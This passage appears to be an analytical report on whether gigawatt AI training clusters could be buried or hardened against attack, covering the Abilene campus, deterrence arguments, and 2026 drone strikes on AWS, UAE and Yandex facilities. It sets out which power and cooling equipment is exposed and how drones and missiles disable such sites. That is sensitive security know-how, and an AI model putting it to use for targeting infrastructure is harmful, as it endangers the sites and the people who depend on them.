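# Underground and hardened data centers for frontier AI training

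## What a gigawatt training cluster is and what hardening it would mean

An underground data center is a computing site in a mine, a tunnel or a purpose-dug chamber. A hardened data center is one, above or below ground, built or altered to withstand attack with armor, burial, duplicated equipment or active defenses such as interceptor missiles. Small examples of both have existed for decades, but the sites that train the most capable AI models are far larger. The biggest draw about as much electricity as a city, and no publicly known one is underground. Whether anyone could bury or armor a site that large and keep it running under attack depends partly on the weapons and the rock, but mostly on what the site needs continuously from outside.

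Such a site houses a training cluster, a large group of AI chips connected by fast networks so that they can train one model together. Training takes weeks or months of calculation to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. The chips have to exchange results throughout, so developers like to keep them in one place. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that linking several sites adds points of failure. A developer who could spread the work over many towns would have less need of a hardened site, but in late 2025 Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for another two years.

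### One campus, from the substation to the chillers

The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, is among the best documented of these sites. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built it; Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, last updated in November 2026, the campus has eight buildings with an IT load of 103 MW each, or 824 MW in all. IT load is the power the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and conversion losses. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the buildings, and Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the last two were running by November. Abilene ranks third in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW and xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor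 of 1.4 of the true value.

The site covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers). Crusoe (2025) put the floor area at about 4 million square feet (37 hectares) and the total power capacity at 1.2 GW.

The campus draws electricity from the Texas grid through two substations, which lower its voltage. The larger substation can pass 1 GW. The campus also has a gas-turbine plant. Crusoe described the turbines in 2025 as a backup supply, but the grid could not deliver enough power in time, and Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that the company now uses the 300 MW plant to supplement the utility. The plant alone could supply a quarter of the campus's power.

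Inside the buildings, the power goes to racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall that each take up about half a square meter of floor. The standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and draws more than 100 kW, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000 GPUs. (The company's announcement has "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", which would mean 50,000 racks, but Epoch AI reads such phrases as a count of GPUs, and only that reading fits the power figures.) That makes about 700 racks per building and 5,600 on the campus. Together they cover about 2,800 square meters, less than 1% of the floor area. Aisles, pipes, pumps and electrical rooms take up much of the rest, and an executive quoted by Saxena noted that generators and batteries still need substantial space even as racks get denser.

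A liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, absorbs their heat and passes it to a loop of water, which carries it outdoors. Engineers call the last step, releasing the heat into air, water or ground, heat rejection. At Abilene, rows of air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines with 24 fans each, cool the water before it recirculates. Other sites evaporate water in cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a worked example of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, where seven towers have a combined capacity of about 210 MW. A site with 1 GW of heat to reject would need about 33 towers of that size. Both chillers and towers have to stand in the open because they release heat into the surrounding air.

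### The example cluster

Every calculation from here on uses the same hypothetical site, the example cluster, which draws 1 GW. Epoch AI assumes by default that the largest cloud companies' sites draw 1.2 times their IT load, which would leave about 830 MW for computing. This assumption is generous. Epoch AI puts Abilene's total draw at 147 MW per building, or 1.4 times its IT load, and at that ratio only 700 MW would be left.

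The cluster turns the full gigawatt it draws into heat. A chip stores no energy and does no mechanical work, so all the power it draws becomes heat almost immediately. The power that transformers, pumps and fans use also becomes heat. Any power plant on the site would add its own waste heat.

The number of racks depends on how much power each one draws. At Abilene, 694 racks share 103 MW, or 148 kW per rack. That figure includes Epoch AI's allowance of 14% on top of server power for network switches, storage and other shared equipment. Without it, each rack draws 130 kW. The Gradient Flow newsletter *AI's Design Constraints You Can't Abstract Away* cites a projection of 650 kW for future racks. That is weak evidence for a design figure, so the 600 kW case below is best read as a test of what much denser equipment would change.

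| Quantity | Example cluster | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power drawn | 1,000 MW | definition |
| IT load | about 830 MW | 1,000 ÷ 1.2 |
| Heat to reject | 1,000 MW | all power drawn |
| Racks at 130 kW | about 6,400 | 830,000 kW ÷ 130 kW |
| Racks at 600 kW | about 1,400 | 830,000 kW ÷ 600 kW |
| GPUs, present generation | about 400,000 | scaled from Abilene |

Both rack counts assume that AI racks draw the whole IT load. Excluding the shared equipment lowers them to about 5,600 and 1,200, which hardly matters for excavation. Going from 130 to 600 kW per rack matters much more, because the same computing would fit in less than a quarter as many racks and the owner could dig a smaller hall, though the heat would still be 1 GW.

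### Surviving, running and hiding

Hardening a data center can mean pursuing any of three aims, and a design that meets one can fail the others completely.

Surviving an attack means that the staff are safe and the chips and saved work are still usable, even if the site is then offline for months. The saved work is the easiest to protect. Developers regularly store a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that lets them resume training, and they can keep more copies in another city. The chips are harder to replace. A buyer cannot get hundreds of thousands of them in a week, and in Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networks account for $26 billion of the $38 billion that a gigawatt of IT load costs.

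Running during an attack requires much more. Power, cooling and communications must not fail for longer than batteries and stored cold water can cover. Most of the equipment that provides them stands outside, so an attacker can stop the cluster without reaching the chips. Even a hall under a hundred meters of granite could be shut down this way on the first day. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) warns that the loss of cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Military planners use the term "functional defeat" for stopping a buried site from working by cutting its entrances, air, power, cooling or communications while leaving its rooms intact.

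Concealment is the third aim, and perhaps the least promising for a site of this size. Epoch AI's analysts identify AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substations, and count the fans to estimate how much power a site uses. Construction also reveals a site. Abilene had about 3,000 workers from several organizations in July 2025, and vetting all of them would have been hard. Burial would hide the roofs, but the site would still have to release its heat somewhere. Concealment also conflicts with keeping a site running through an attack, because a second and third cooling plant would help it keep running but would add to the equipment visible in satellite images.

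### The weapons

Small drones, among the cheapest weapons a data center might face, carry between a few kilograms and a few tens of kilograms of explosive. That is too little to bring down a heavy concrete structure but enough to disable a chiller or a transformer. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Gulf region in March 2026. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, jamming and air defense as the available countermeasures, but doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the power supply.

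Cruise and ballistic missiles carry several hundred kilograms of explosive over hundreds or thousands of kilometers and often land within meters of the aim point. One hit can wreck a computing hall or a substation. Dozens of states have such missiles. An ordinary data center is built much like a warehouse, so its only protection against them is air defense and distance.

Penetrators are bombs or warheads that pass through rock or concrete before they explode. Protection against them depends on overburden, the rock or soil above an underground room. The heaviest penetrator in service, the American GBU-57, weighs about 13.6 tonnes. The United States dropped it on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, in June 2025. Very few states have both a weapon of this kind and an aircraft that can carry it.

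Nine states have nuclear weapons. A nuclear burst at or just below the surface sends a far stronger shock into the ground than any conventional bomb, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude burst can damage electronics and power grids across a wide region. An owner may reasonably decide not to design for nuclear attack, reasoning that a state that uses nuclear weapons to stop a training run has started a war in which the run no longer matters much. The owner would then be relying on the attacker's restraint, rather than on the rock above the facility, for protection against nuclear attack.

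So "hardened" means little unless the writer specifies the weapon and the goal. A concrete wall around the transformers may be a good way to keep the cluster running through a drone raid, but it would do nothing against a ballistic missile.

### The deterrence argument of 2025

Owners of ordinary data centers have long worried about fire, flood and burglars. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought wide attention to the idea that a state might bomb a training cluster to stop the training. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

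Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing toward superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens every other state. If it loses control of the system, all of them are in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate them. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is complete, and since every major power can foresee this, each should hesitate to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The means they list escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then to physical strikes on data centers. They add that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and that their paper describes a deterrence dynamic and does not advocate attacks on other countries'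 AI facilities.

The standoff holds only while the clusters remain vulnerable, so successful hardening would end it. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and so expect a determined state to consider burial. They think burial would fail for several reasons. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual, and the cost could climb into "the several hundreds of billions", leaving less money for chips. Cooling would be harder than in any smaller underground facility, and expanding the cluster tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers would remain a threat, and rivals could sabotage the site during the long construction or threaten something else the state values.

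Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers in remote places to keep cities out of the crossfire of a strike, rather than to protect the data centers themselves. The superpowers once placed missile silos far from major cities for the same reason. The paper advises against hardening massive data centers, which it calls "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise," and favors formal understandings between states not to attempt it, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited defenses against ballistic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that mere rumors of a fortified cluster could alarm a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the same danger, counting preventive war among the catastrophic risks of the race.

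Hendrycks and colleagues give no calculation or reference for their time and cost figures, which are hard to reconcile with a site like Abilene. That campus took 29 months from land clearing to the estimated start of operations in the last buildings. Three to five times as long would be seven to twelve years, rather more than the "several additional years" they mention. Epoch AI puts Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, so a cost of several hundred billion would mean that burial made the entire campus, chips included, many times more expensive. They may have had a much larger cluster in mind, but they do not give its size. Their point about expansion looks stronger. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of IT load in 2028, almost three times that of the example cluster. A state that began digging for one gigawatt today could find the hall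 too small before any racks were installed.

Engineering analysis can test the claims about time, cost, cooling and expansion. It is much less useful for assessing the other objections, because an insider with a password is equally dangerous whether the data center is underground or above ground.

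## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers and protection above ground

The data centers that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026 belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. The National (2026) reported that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on them. They were not training clusters, but they needed power and cooling just as a training cluster does. AWS published an almost hour-by-hour log of the failures.

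Amazon divides its cloud into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone is a group of one or more data centers with its own power supply, and the UAE region has three zones. A region's zones lie within 100 km of each other so that data can be copied between them quickly. If a fire or electrical fault stops one zone, the others take over.

### Fire, power and water

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, what AWS at first called "objects" struck a data center in one of its UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power, including its generators, while it fought the fire. For nearly five hours, AWS told customers only about a power problem, then said it was waiting for permission to restore power.

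Backup generators, the usual remedy for a power failure, did not help here because firefighters will not spray water into a building with live circuits. Twice as many generators would not have helped either. Separate buildings with independent circuits would help more, since firefighters could cut power to one and leave the rest running.

On the morning of 2 March, about 17 hours after its first notice, Amazon began investigating faults in Bahrain and, three minutes later, in a second UAE zone. The timing suggests a coordinated attack, though the log doesn't include impact times for either. Amazon first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, as The Stack pointed out. Drones had hit two facilities in the UAE directly. In Bahrain, one had struck close to a facility and left a whole zone without power.

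AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from putting out the fires. Water can ruin racks that the blast and flames missed, so a small warhead may lead to the loss of far more equipment than it could destroy by itself. Amazon has not disclosed its losses by cause or the number and type of drones, so nobody outside the company can say how much explosive it took to disable a zone.

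The loss of the first zone did limited harm to the region. Amazon's main storage service, which can survive the loss of one zone, kept working normally. When the second zone failed, requests to store or fetch data failed at high rates. The third zone was undamaged, but customers could not start new machines in it because it relied on services that the other two had helped run.

A training cluster has much less redundancy. All its chips work on one model, so losing one of eight buildings would stop the whole run until engineers could restart it from a checkpoint on the remaining machines.

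### Eight months of outage

Amazon's forecasts grew longer as engineers saw more of the damage. The table follows the notices from AWS.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One zone without power; recovery "multiple hours away" | Working |
| 2 March | Second zone without power; recovery to take at least a day | One zone without power; recovery to take at least a day |
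| April | Still impaired | Second zone fails; whole region offline |
| 30 April | Unable to support customers reliably; repairs to take several months | Unavailable; repairs to take several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in the first damaged zone beyond recovery | Data held only in this region beyond recovery |
| Mid-November | Incident still open | Incident still open |

The failure in April probably followed another attack. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) dates a strike to 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. According to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026), the Financial Times identified the premises as Amazon's, based on a single source.

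In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles. The it-daily article *Renewed Attack* found no independent confirmation, and customers would not have noticed a strike because the region had already been offline for months. If the claim is true, missiles caused some of the damage that led to the September announcement. The Bahrain losses are therefore weaker evidence of the damage drones can do than the March failures in the UAE.

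The September notices covered data "hosted exclusively" in the lost locations. Customers with copies in another region could restore them, and Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved by then. Two days after the first strike, Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, said that the cheapest protection for data is a copy in a different region (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Such a copy protects checkpoints but not buildings or chips. More than eight months after the first strike, Amazon had not restored normal service in either region, and a training run that needed those sites would have missed its entire schedule.

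### The redesign of the UAE campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for AI data centers soon after the attacks started. The largest project is a 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW, five times the draw of the example cluster. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project with American partners. In April, Iran's armed forces named its first phase, Stargate UAE, as a possible target in a video that included a map of the site. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

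Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published on 11 September 2026, cited six unnamed sources, including an American official and executives who knew about the discussions. Four said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Three said the new design included jamming equipment and interceptors against drones and missiles, and another expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion, would go ahead with some added protection against air attack.

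G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details for security and resilience. Both accounts can be true, because the reported changes mostly affect unbuilt phases. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

Later reports have added little. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) noted that Dubai might also put parts of its new airport below ground. In mid-October, after Ukrainian drones disabled three Russian data centers, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* still described the campus as "reportedly under review". It added that Iran's security chief had just threatened data centers and undersea cables if the fighting resumed.

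Splitting the campus would limit what the UAE could lose in one attack. It would also make air defense more expensive, because one battery of short-range interceptors might cover a campus five kilometers across but not five sites in different parts of the country. The declared purpose of Stargate UAE is to serve Emirati ministries and companies, and data centers that answer users' requests can work independently of each other. Training a single model across scattered sites is much harder. If each new site drew a gigawatt, it could still hold a large training cluster, but with all the weak points of the example cluster.

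The UAE's mountains are in its north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so defenders would have less warning of an attack there.

### What a wall can stop

Ordinary data centers already have some physical protection, mostly against people on the ground. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that owners install vehicle barriers, fences and blast-proof windows because they worry about car bombs and smuggled explosives. Missiles have "not been the top priority", and fences don't stop a drone from hitting the roof.

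Ukraine has the most experience with armoring infrastructure against air attack. Russia has been bombing its power grid since October 2022, and large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, are among the main targets. Ukrainian officials distinguish three levels of protection. The first is sandbags and gabions (wire baskets full of stone) stacked around a transformer to stop fragments from nearby explosions. The second is a reinforced-concrete shelter that should survive a direct hit from a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers. The third is a far heavier structure meant to withstand missiles. It costs much more and takes longer to build, and Ukraine has completed few of them.

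Ukrenergo, the grid operator, credits the second-level shelters with saving transformers from drones but does not count on them to survive a direct missile hit. Ukraine keeps much of the damage to its grid secret, so outsiders cannot check the success rate.

The two weapons differ in their explosive, but the difference in speed matters more. A drone usually explodes against the outside of a thick wall, while a missile can drive its warhead through and explode inside. The energy available for breaking through is ½mv², where m is the weapon's mass and v is its speed at impact. The figures below use round values for typical weapons.

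| Weapon | Mass | Speed | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range attack drone | 200 kg | 50 m/s | 0.25 MJ |
| Cruise missile | 1,000 kg | 250 m/s | 31 MJ |
| Ballistic missile warhead | 500 kg | 1,500 m/s | 560 MJ |

The cruise missile arrives with about 125 times as much energy as the drone, and the ballistic warhead with more than 2,000 times as much, so adding a little concrete to a drone shelter will not make it strong enough to stop either one.

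Drone shelters for the main transformers would be a minor expense for the example cluster. If it has four 250 MW transformers and a spare, and each needs a shelter measuring 20 by 15 by 12 meters inside, with walls and a roof one meter thick, then each shelter takes about 1,300 cubic meters of concrete. At an assumed $1,000 per cubic meter in place, the concrete would cost $1.3 million per shelter, or $6.5 million for all five, before foundations, doors and fire protection. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be about 0.2% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene.

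### Why the cooling plant has to stay exposed

A transformer suits a concrete shelter because it turns less than 1% of the power that passes through it into heat. One rated at 250 MW gives off only a megawatt or two, which fairly small vents can release. The example cluster's cooling plant, by contrast, has to release 1,000 MW of heat.

If air-cooled chillers do that work and warm the air by 15°C, they need about 55,000 cubic meters of air per second:

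1,000,000,000 W ÷ (1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg·°C × 15°C) ≈ 55,000 m³/s

At five meters per second, that much air needs 11,000 square meters of intake openings and the same area of exhaust openings, so a concrete roof over the chillers would have to be mostly holes. Steel mesh lets air through and can detonate a drone a few meters before it reaches a chiller, but fragments still fly through the gaps, and the mesh would hardly slow a missile.

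Spare capacity protects this equipment better. A cluster with cooling towers the size of those Epoch AI describes in Omaha would need about 33, so losing one would remove about 3% of its cooling. With ten spares, it could lose ten towers and still run at full power. The pumps and main pipes that the towers share are a greater weakness, since one hit could disable many towers at once, but they give off little heat and can go behind concrete or below ground. Spares would also help after a missile strike if the towers stood far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy several.

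### Interceptors and jamming

Active defenses can protect equipment that walls cannot, but only if very few weapons get through. In Bahrain, a single near miss took a zone offline. Suppose that 20 drones attack and the defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 20 is then 12% (0.9^20), and on average two get through. With a 99% chance per drone, the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82%. Real interceptions are not independent, because a swarm can exhaust the interceptors or saturate the radar, which makes later drones more likely to get through.

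Jamming can cut a drone's radio link or block its satellite navigation, but a drone flying to a fixed target can continue on inertial sensors, which estimate its position from its own movements. It will probably miss a particular transformer, but a campus of several square kilometers is much easier to hit.

Jesse Marks, a commentator whom Jones quotes, argues that data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have long defended. He thinks the risk depends on whether governments include data centers in the same air defenses or treat them as commercial property outside the protected area. The comparison is reasonable with respect to missile vulnerability, but interceptors are scarce in a war, and a government that has to choose between a data center and a desalination plant will probably protect the desalination plant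 because it supplies drinking water.

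## Russia's plan to put data centers underground

Russian officials proposed putting data centers underground within weeks of Ukraine's first strikes on data centers in Russia. Russia had bombed data centers in Kyiv, and Ukraine began striking Russian ones in response in October 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). Ukrainian drones attacked five sites in eleven days. Three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and a large cloud business and trains its own language models. The others belonged to the bank Sberbank and the social media company VK.

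### Five sites in eleven days

The capacities below come from Tatar-inform's *Путин поручил утвердить программу создания ЦОДов в угледобывающих регионах* (2026), and the dates of the last two attacks come from Expert's *Владимир Путин поручил составить план строительства ЦОДов в регионах угледобычи* (2026).

| Date | Site | Capacity | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | about 12 MW | Fire; whole site stopped |
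| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | 63 MW | Several modules stopped |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | about 40 MW | Whole site stopped |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | – | Bank confirmed the attack, said services were normal |
| 18 October | VK, Leningrad Region | – | Attack reported, no details of damage |

The Sasovo data center shares its grounds with Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies the defense industry, so Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* left open which of the two Ukraine was targeting. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three nights made it more likely that the target was the data center.

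Kaluga's 63 MW is its design capacity. The grid operator gave its maximum consumption as 49 MW in 2024, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. Even at design capacity, the three Yandex sites total 115 MW, little more than a tenth of what the example cluster draws.

A source who knows Yandex's systems told The Bell, a Russian business outlet, that the company could lose one data center without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* relays this estimate, which roughly matched what happened. After the third strike, Yandex users in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia also had outages, and a pizza chain that relied on Yandex's cloud could not take orders even in its restaurants.

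Repairs were slow. On 26 October, 360.ru's *«Яндекс» вывез три суперкомпьютера в новые места* reported that some customers of Yandex's file storage service still could not reach all their files. A month later, CNews' *Путин поручил строить «дата-центры судного дня» в угледобывающих регионах России* (2026) said that online services had not fully recovered. According to Meduza, IT market sources expected that replacing Yandex's equipment would take up to six months.

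What happened at Balakovo is less clear. A Sberbank executive quoted in TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026) said that all the bank's systems were working without disruption. But Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* describes the facility as still under construction. If it wasn't yet running the bank's services, even severe damage to the building would not have disrupted them.

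### Yandex's supercomputers

Unlike the Amazon facilities in the Gulf, two of the Yandex sites held training clusters, though small ones. Sasovo housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed a third, Galushkin.

On 15 October, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished an article by the outlet T-invariant, which argued that all three had probably suffered serious damage from fire and smoke. Its reasoning was that the halls are cooled with outside air, so the fans may have drawn soot over the electronics. Cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) then repeated these claims as fact.

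Yandex did not comment on the machines' condition until 26 October, when it said that they were undamaged and that it had moved them out and was installing them at separate new sites. It gave no restart date, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers, but it had access to the machines, while T-invariant's specialists seem to have reasoned from the cooling design. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either version.

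Even by Yandex's account, the strikes halted training, though the machines may have survived. Two of them were out of use from 8 October and the third from 11 October because their chips were being moved, and all three were still being installed on 26 October.

Yandex could move its three supercomputers only because they are small. Life.ru's *«Яндекс» перевёз три суперкомпьютера на новые площадки после атак на дата-центры* gives peak speeds that add up to about 70 petaflops (70,000 trillion calculations per second). The machines use Nvidia A100 GPUs, which Nvidia rates at up to 19.5 teraflops each on the same kind of calculation, so together they contain roughly 3,600 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 450 servers, which trucks can carry. The example cluster has about 400,000 GPUs, and its owner would have to find another site with a spare gigawatt of power and cooling before moving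 them.

The soot theory matters for design even if it is wrong about Yandex. A cluster like Abilene is liquid-cooled, so outside smoke has a less direct route to the chips. An underground hall would still need fresh air for its staff, and its operators would need to be able to filter or close the intakes during a fire.

### What the ministry recommends

On 25 October the business daily Kommersant published the main points of guidelines that a task force at Russia's Digital Development Ministry had approved. Its reporters had a copy, and the ministry confirmed that it had finished the text and sent it out. According to Kommersant's *Данные прикроют с воздуха* (2026), the guidelines cover existing data centers as well as planned ones and sort the critical ones into three categories:

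- K1: strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. Underground, rock or bunker siting is "preferable".
- K2: sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or industry, where disruption could last four hours or more. Permanent surface structures are acceptable.
- K3: corporate sites whose loss would seriously hurt particular organizations but not the state. Ordinary surface buildings are acceptable.

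Journalists disagreed about how firm the advice for K1 is. The Insider wrote in *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* that strategic sites still under construction "should be placed underground or in bunker-type facilities". The Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt, in *„Turime lįsti po žeme“*, called underground siting necessary. Cybernews, in *Russia desperate to camouflage its data centers*, found only a hint that the government was considering it. Kommersant's "preferable" deserves the most weight because its reporters had the document. The ministry recommends burial as the first choice for the most important sites but doesn't require it.

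The minister, Maksut Shadayev, took the same position at an industry conference on 12 November, saying that "it's clear that we need to dig in" and that he would rather see companies go underground than abroad. Life.ru's *Минцифры предложило переносить российские дата-центры под землю* notes that he announced no obligation or deadline.

Under these definitions, a company's frontier training cluster would probably be K3. If it stopped for a month, the owner would lose a lot of money and time, but banks and tax offices would keep working. The ministry ranks sites by how badly and how quickly their failure would disrupt the country, so it would accept an ordinary surface building even for the most valuable chips in Russia. A government that considered AI training strategic would need different criteria.

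The ministry also wants data centers built away from the border, airfields, energy facilities and major transport hubs, with requirements that vary by category. This makes sense because a neighboring facility can attract drones, as Sasovo shows. The rule would be hard to meet for a gigawatt site, which needs either a large power plant nearby or the kind of substation that is itself a target.

As a quicker measure, Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers on 2 November to reserve 10% of their capacity for state needs. Operators can keep using this capacity but must free it within a day of a request. Oleg Izumrudov, who heads an association of Russian storage developers, says in Kommersant's *ЦОДы ищут бункер* that about 30% of commercial capacity stands idle anyway. Spare capacity spread across many buildings could keep websites and payment systems online, but it couldn't support a large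 training run.

### Ten megawatts at a time

Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecom company, has discussed an underground data center with Nornickel, a metals company with deep mines in the Arctic. The talks are at an early stage, and an experimental site would take at least a year. A Rostelecom manager quoted by CNews described three levels of protection: keeping copies of the data at a backup site, spreading computing over distant locations, and finally, for the most serious threats, putting data centers underground.

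Others in the industry told Kommersant why they doubt the idea. Anton Averyanov of the IT group ST IT expects trouble with heat because a buried data center turns into "a kind of bathhouse", even though the ground is cooler than the air. Anton Salov, who runs an association of cloud providers, says that the far north has no trunk data lines, that few specialists want to work there, and that spare parts are scarce and expensive to store on site. Nikita Tsaplin of the hosting company RUVDS worries about water and about the single shaft through which power and data lines usually enter an underground structure.

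Salov's objections concern the Arctic and mostly wouldn't apply to a mine near a city. Tsaplin's point about the shaft is more serious if the site is attacked, because one well-placed weapon could cut every connection at once. A second shaft would help, but it would be another opening to defend. The heat problem depends on the size of the data center, and the sites under discussion are tiny.

Artyom Semenikhin, an independent expert quoted by tv3.lt, forecasts that Russia could have five to ten underground data centers of 5 to 10 MW each by 2031 if the attacks get worse. Another expert in the same article doubts that the format will catch on, because construction is difficult. iKS-Consulting expects building underground to cost 30–40% more than building on the surface. Kommersant's analysts estimate a similar number of sites, which would meet up to 3% of market demand. That share is plausible.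 *России не хватает вычислительных мощностей* (2026) puts Russia's need for extra computing capacity at 2.5–3 GW by 2032–2033, and 3% of that is 75 to 90 MW, which is within the 25 to 100 MW total implied by Semenikhin's forecast.

| | One underground site | All sites in the forecast | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5–10 MW | 25–100 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Share of example cluster | 0.5–1% | 2.5–10% | 100% |
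| Cooling air at a 15°C rise | 275–550 m³/s | 1,400–5,500 m³/s | 55,000 m³/s |

A 10 MW site would need an air intake about ten and a half meters on each side, roughly the size of a large road tunnel, if the air moved at five meters per second. The example cluster would need a hundred such intakes. If all 10 MW went to computing equipment, the site could run about 67 racks of the kind used at Abilene, or some 4,800 GPUs. Under draft Russian criteria from October, a "regional" AI data center needs at least 10 MW and a "federal" one needs 30 MW. Russia could therefore carry out the whole forecast without building an underground site that met the draft federal minimum, let alone one that had to remove a gigawatt of heat.

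### The coal-region program

On 24 November the Kremlin published a list of instructions from Putin, including one on data centers in coal regions. CNews reported it under a headline about "doomsday data centers". Valery Ermakov of Rostelecom had used that phrase in October for reserve sites that could restore services after an attack. ixbt.com called it obvious that coal regions have plenty of room for underground sites.

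Tatar-inform and Prime's *Путин поручил утвердить программу строительства ЦОДов в регионах с развитой добычей угля* (2026) both quote the instruction word for word. The government is to approve, by the end of 2026, a program for building data centers in regions with developed coal mining, above all Kemerovo Region (the Kuzbass) and Yakutia, and to make sure the program goes ahead. The quoted text doesn't mention burial, mines or protection from attack.

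The program's history also suggests a different purpose, which is to find power for data centers and customers for coal. The list follows from Putin's trip to Vladivostok on 2–3 September, five weeks before the first drone reached Sasovo. Vedomosti's *Путин поручил проработать размещение ЦОДов в энергопрофицитных регионах* (2025) reported that he had already asked in December 2025 for proposals to put data centers in regions that might have surplus electricity, using coal and gas power. The ministry's advice to bury data centers came later and from elsewhere, though the government could still combine it with the program before its first progress report, due on 15 January 2027.

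Moving data centers to the Kuzbass could protect them even if they were built above ground. About 80% of Russia's data centers are in or around Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones, whereas the Kuzbass is more than 3,000 km from Ukraine. A drone needs far more fuel to cover that distance, and Russian air defenses have many more hours to find it.

### Why a roofed pit is not a tunnel

In mid-October, Ilya Seredyuk, the governor of Kemerovo Region, proposed putting data centers in worked-out open-pit coal mines. He argued that a pit about 300 meters deep could hold the equipment, and that water and underground rivers could lower the cost of cooling.

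The 300-meter depth would not shield the hall from a bomb that falls into the pit, because miners have already removed the rock above the hall. The bomb would have to get through only the roof, whereas it would have to pass through 300 meters of rock to reach a tunnel at the same depth.

The pit's sides give some cover against weapons that arrive at a shallow angle. If a building stands 500 meters horizontally from the rim of a 300-meter-deep pit, a weapon flying in a straight line has to descend at more than 31° to hit it (the angle whose tangent is 300 ÷ 500). That could disrupt the approach of a low-flying cruise missile. But many attack drones and some cruise missiles can dive more steeply than that, and ballistic warheads usually descend steeply.

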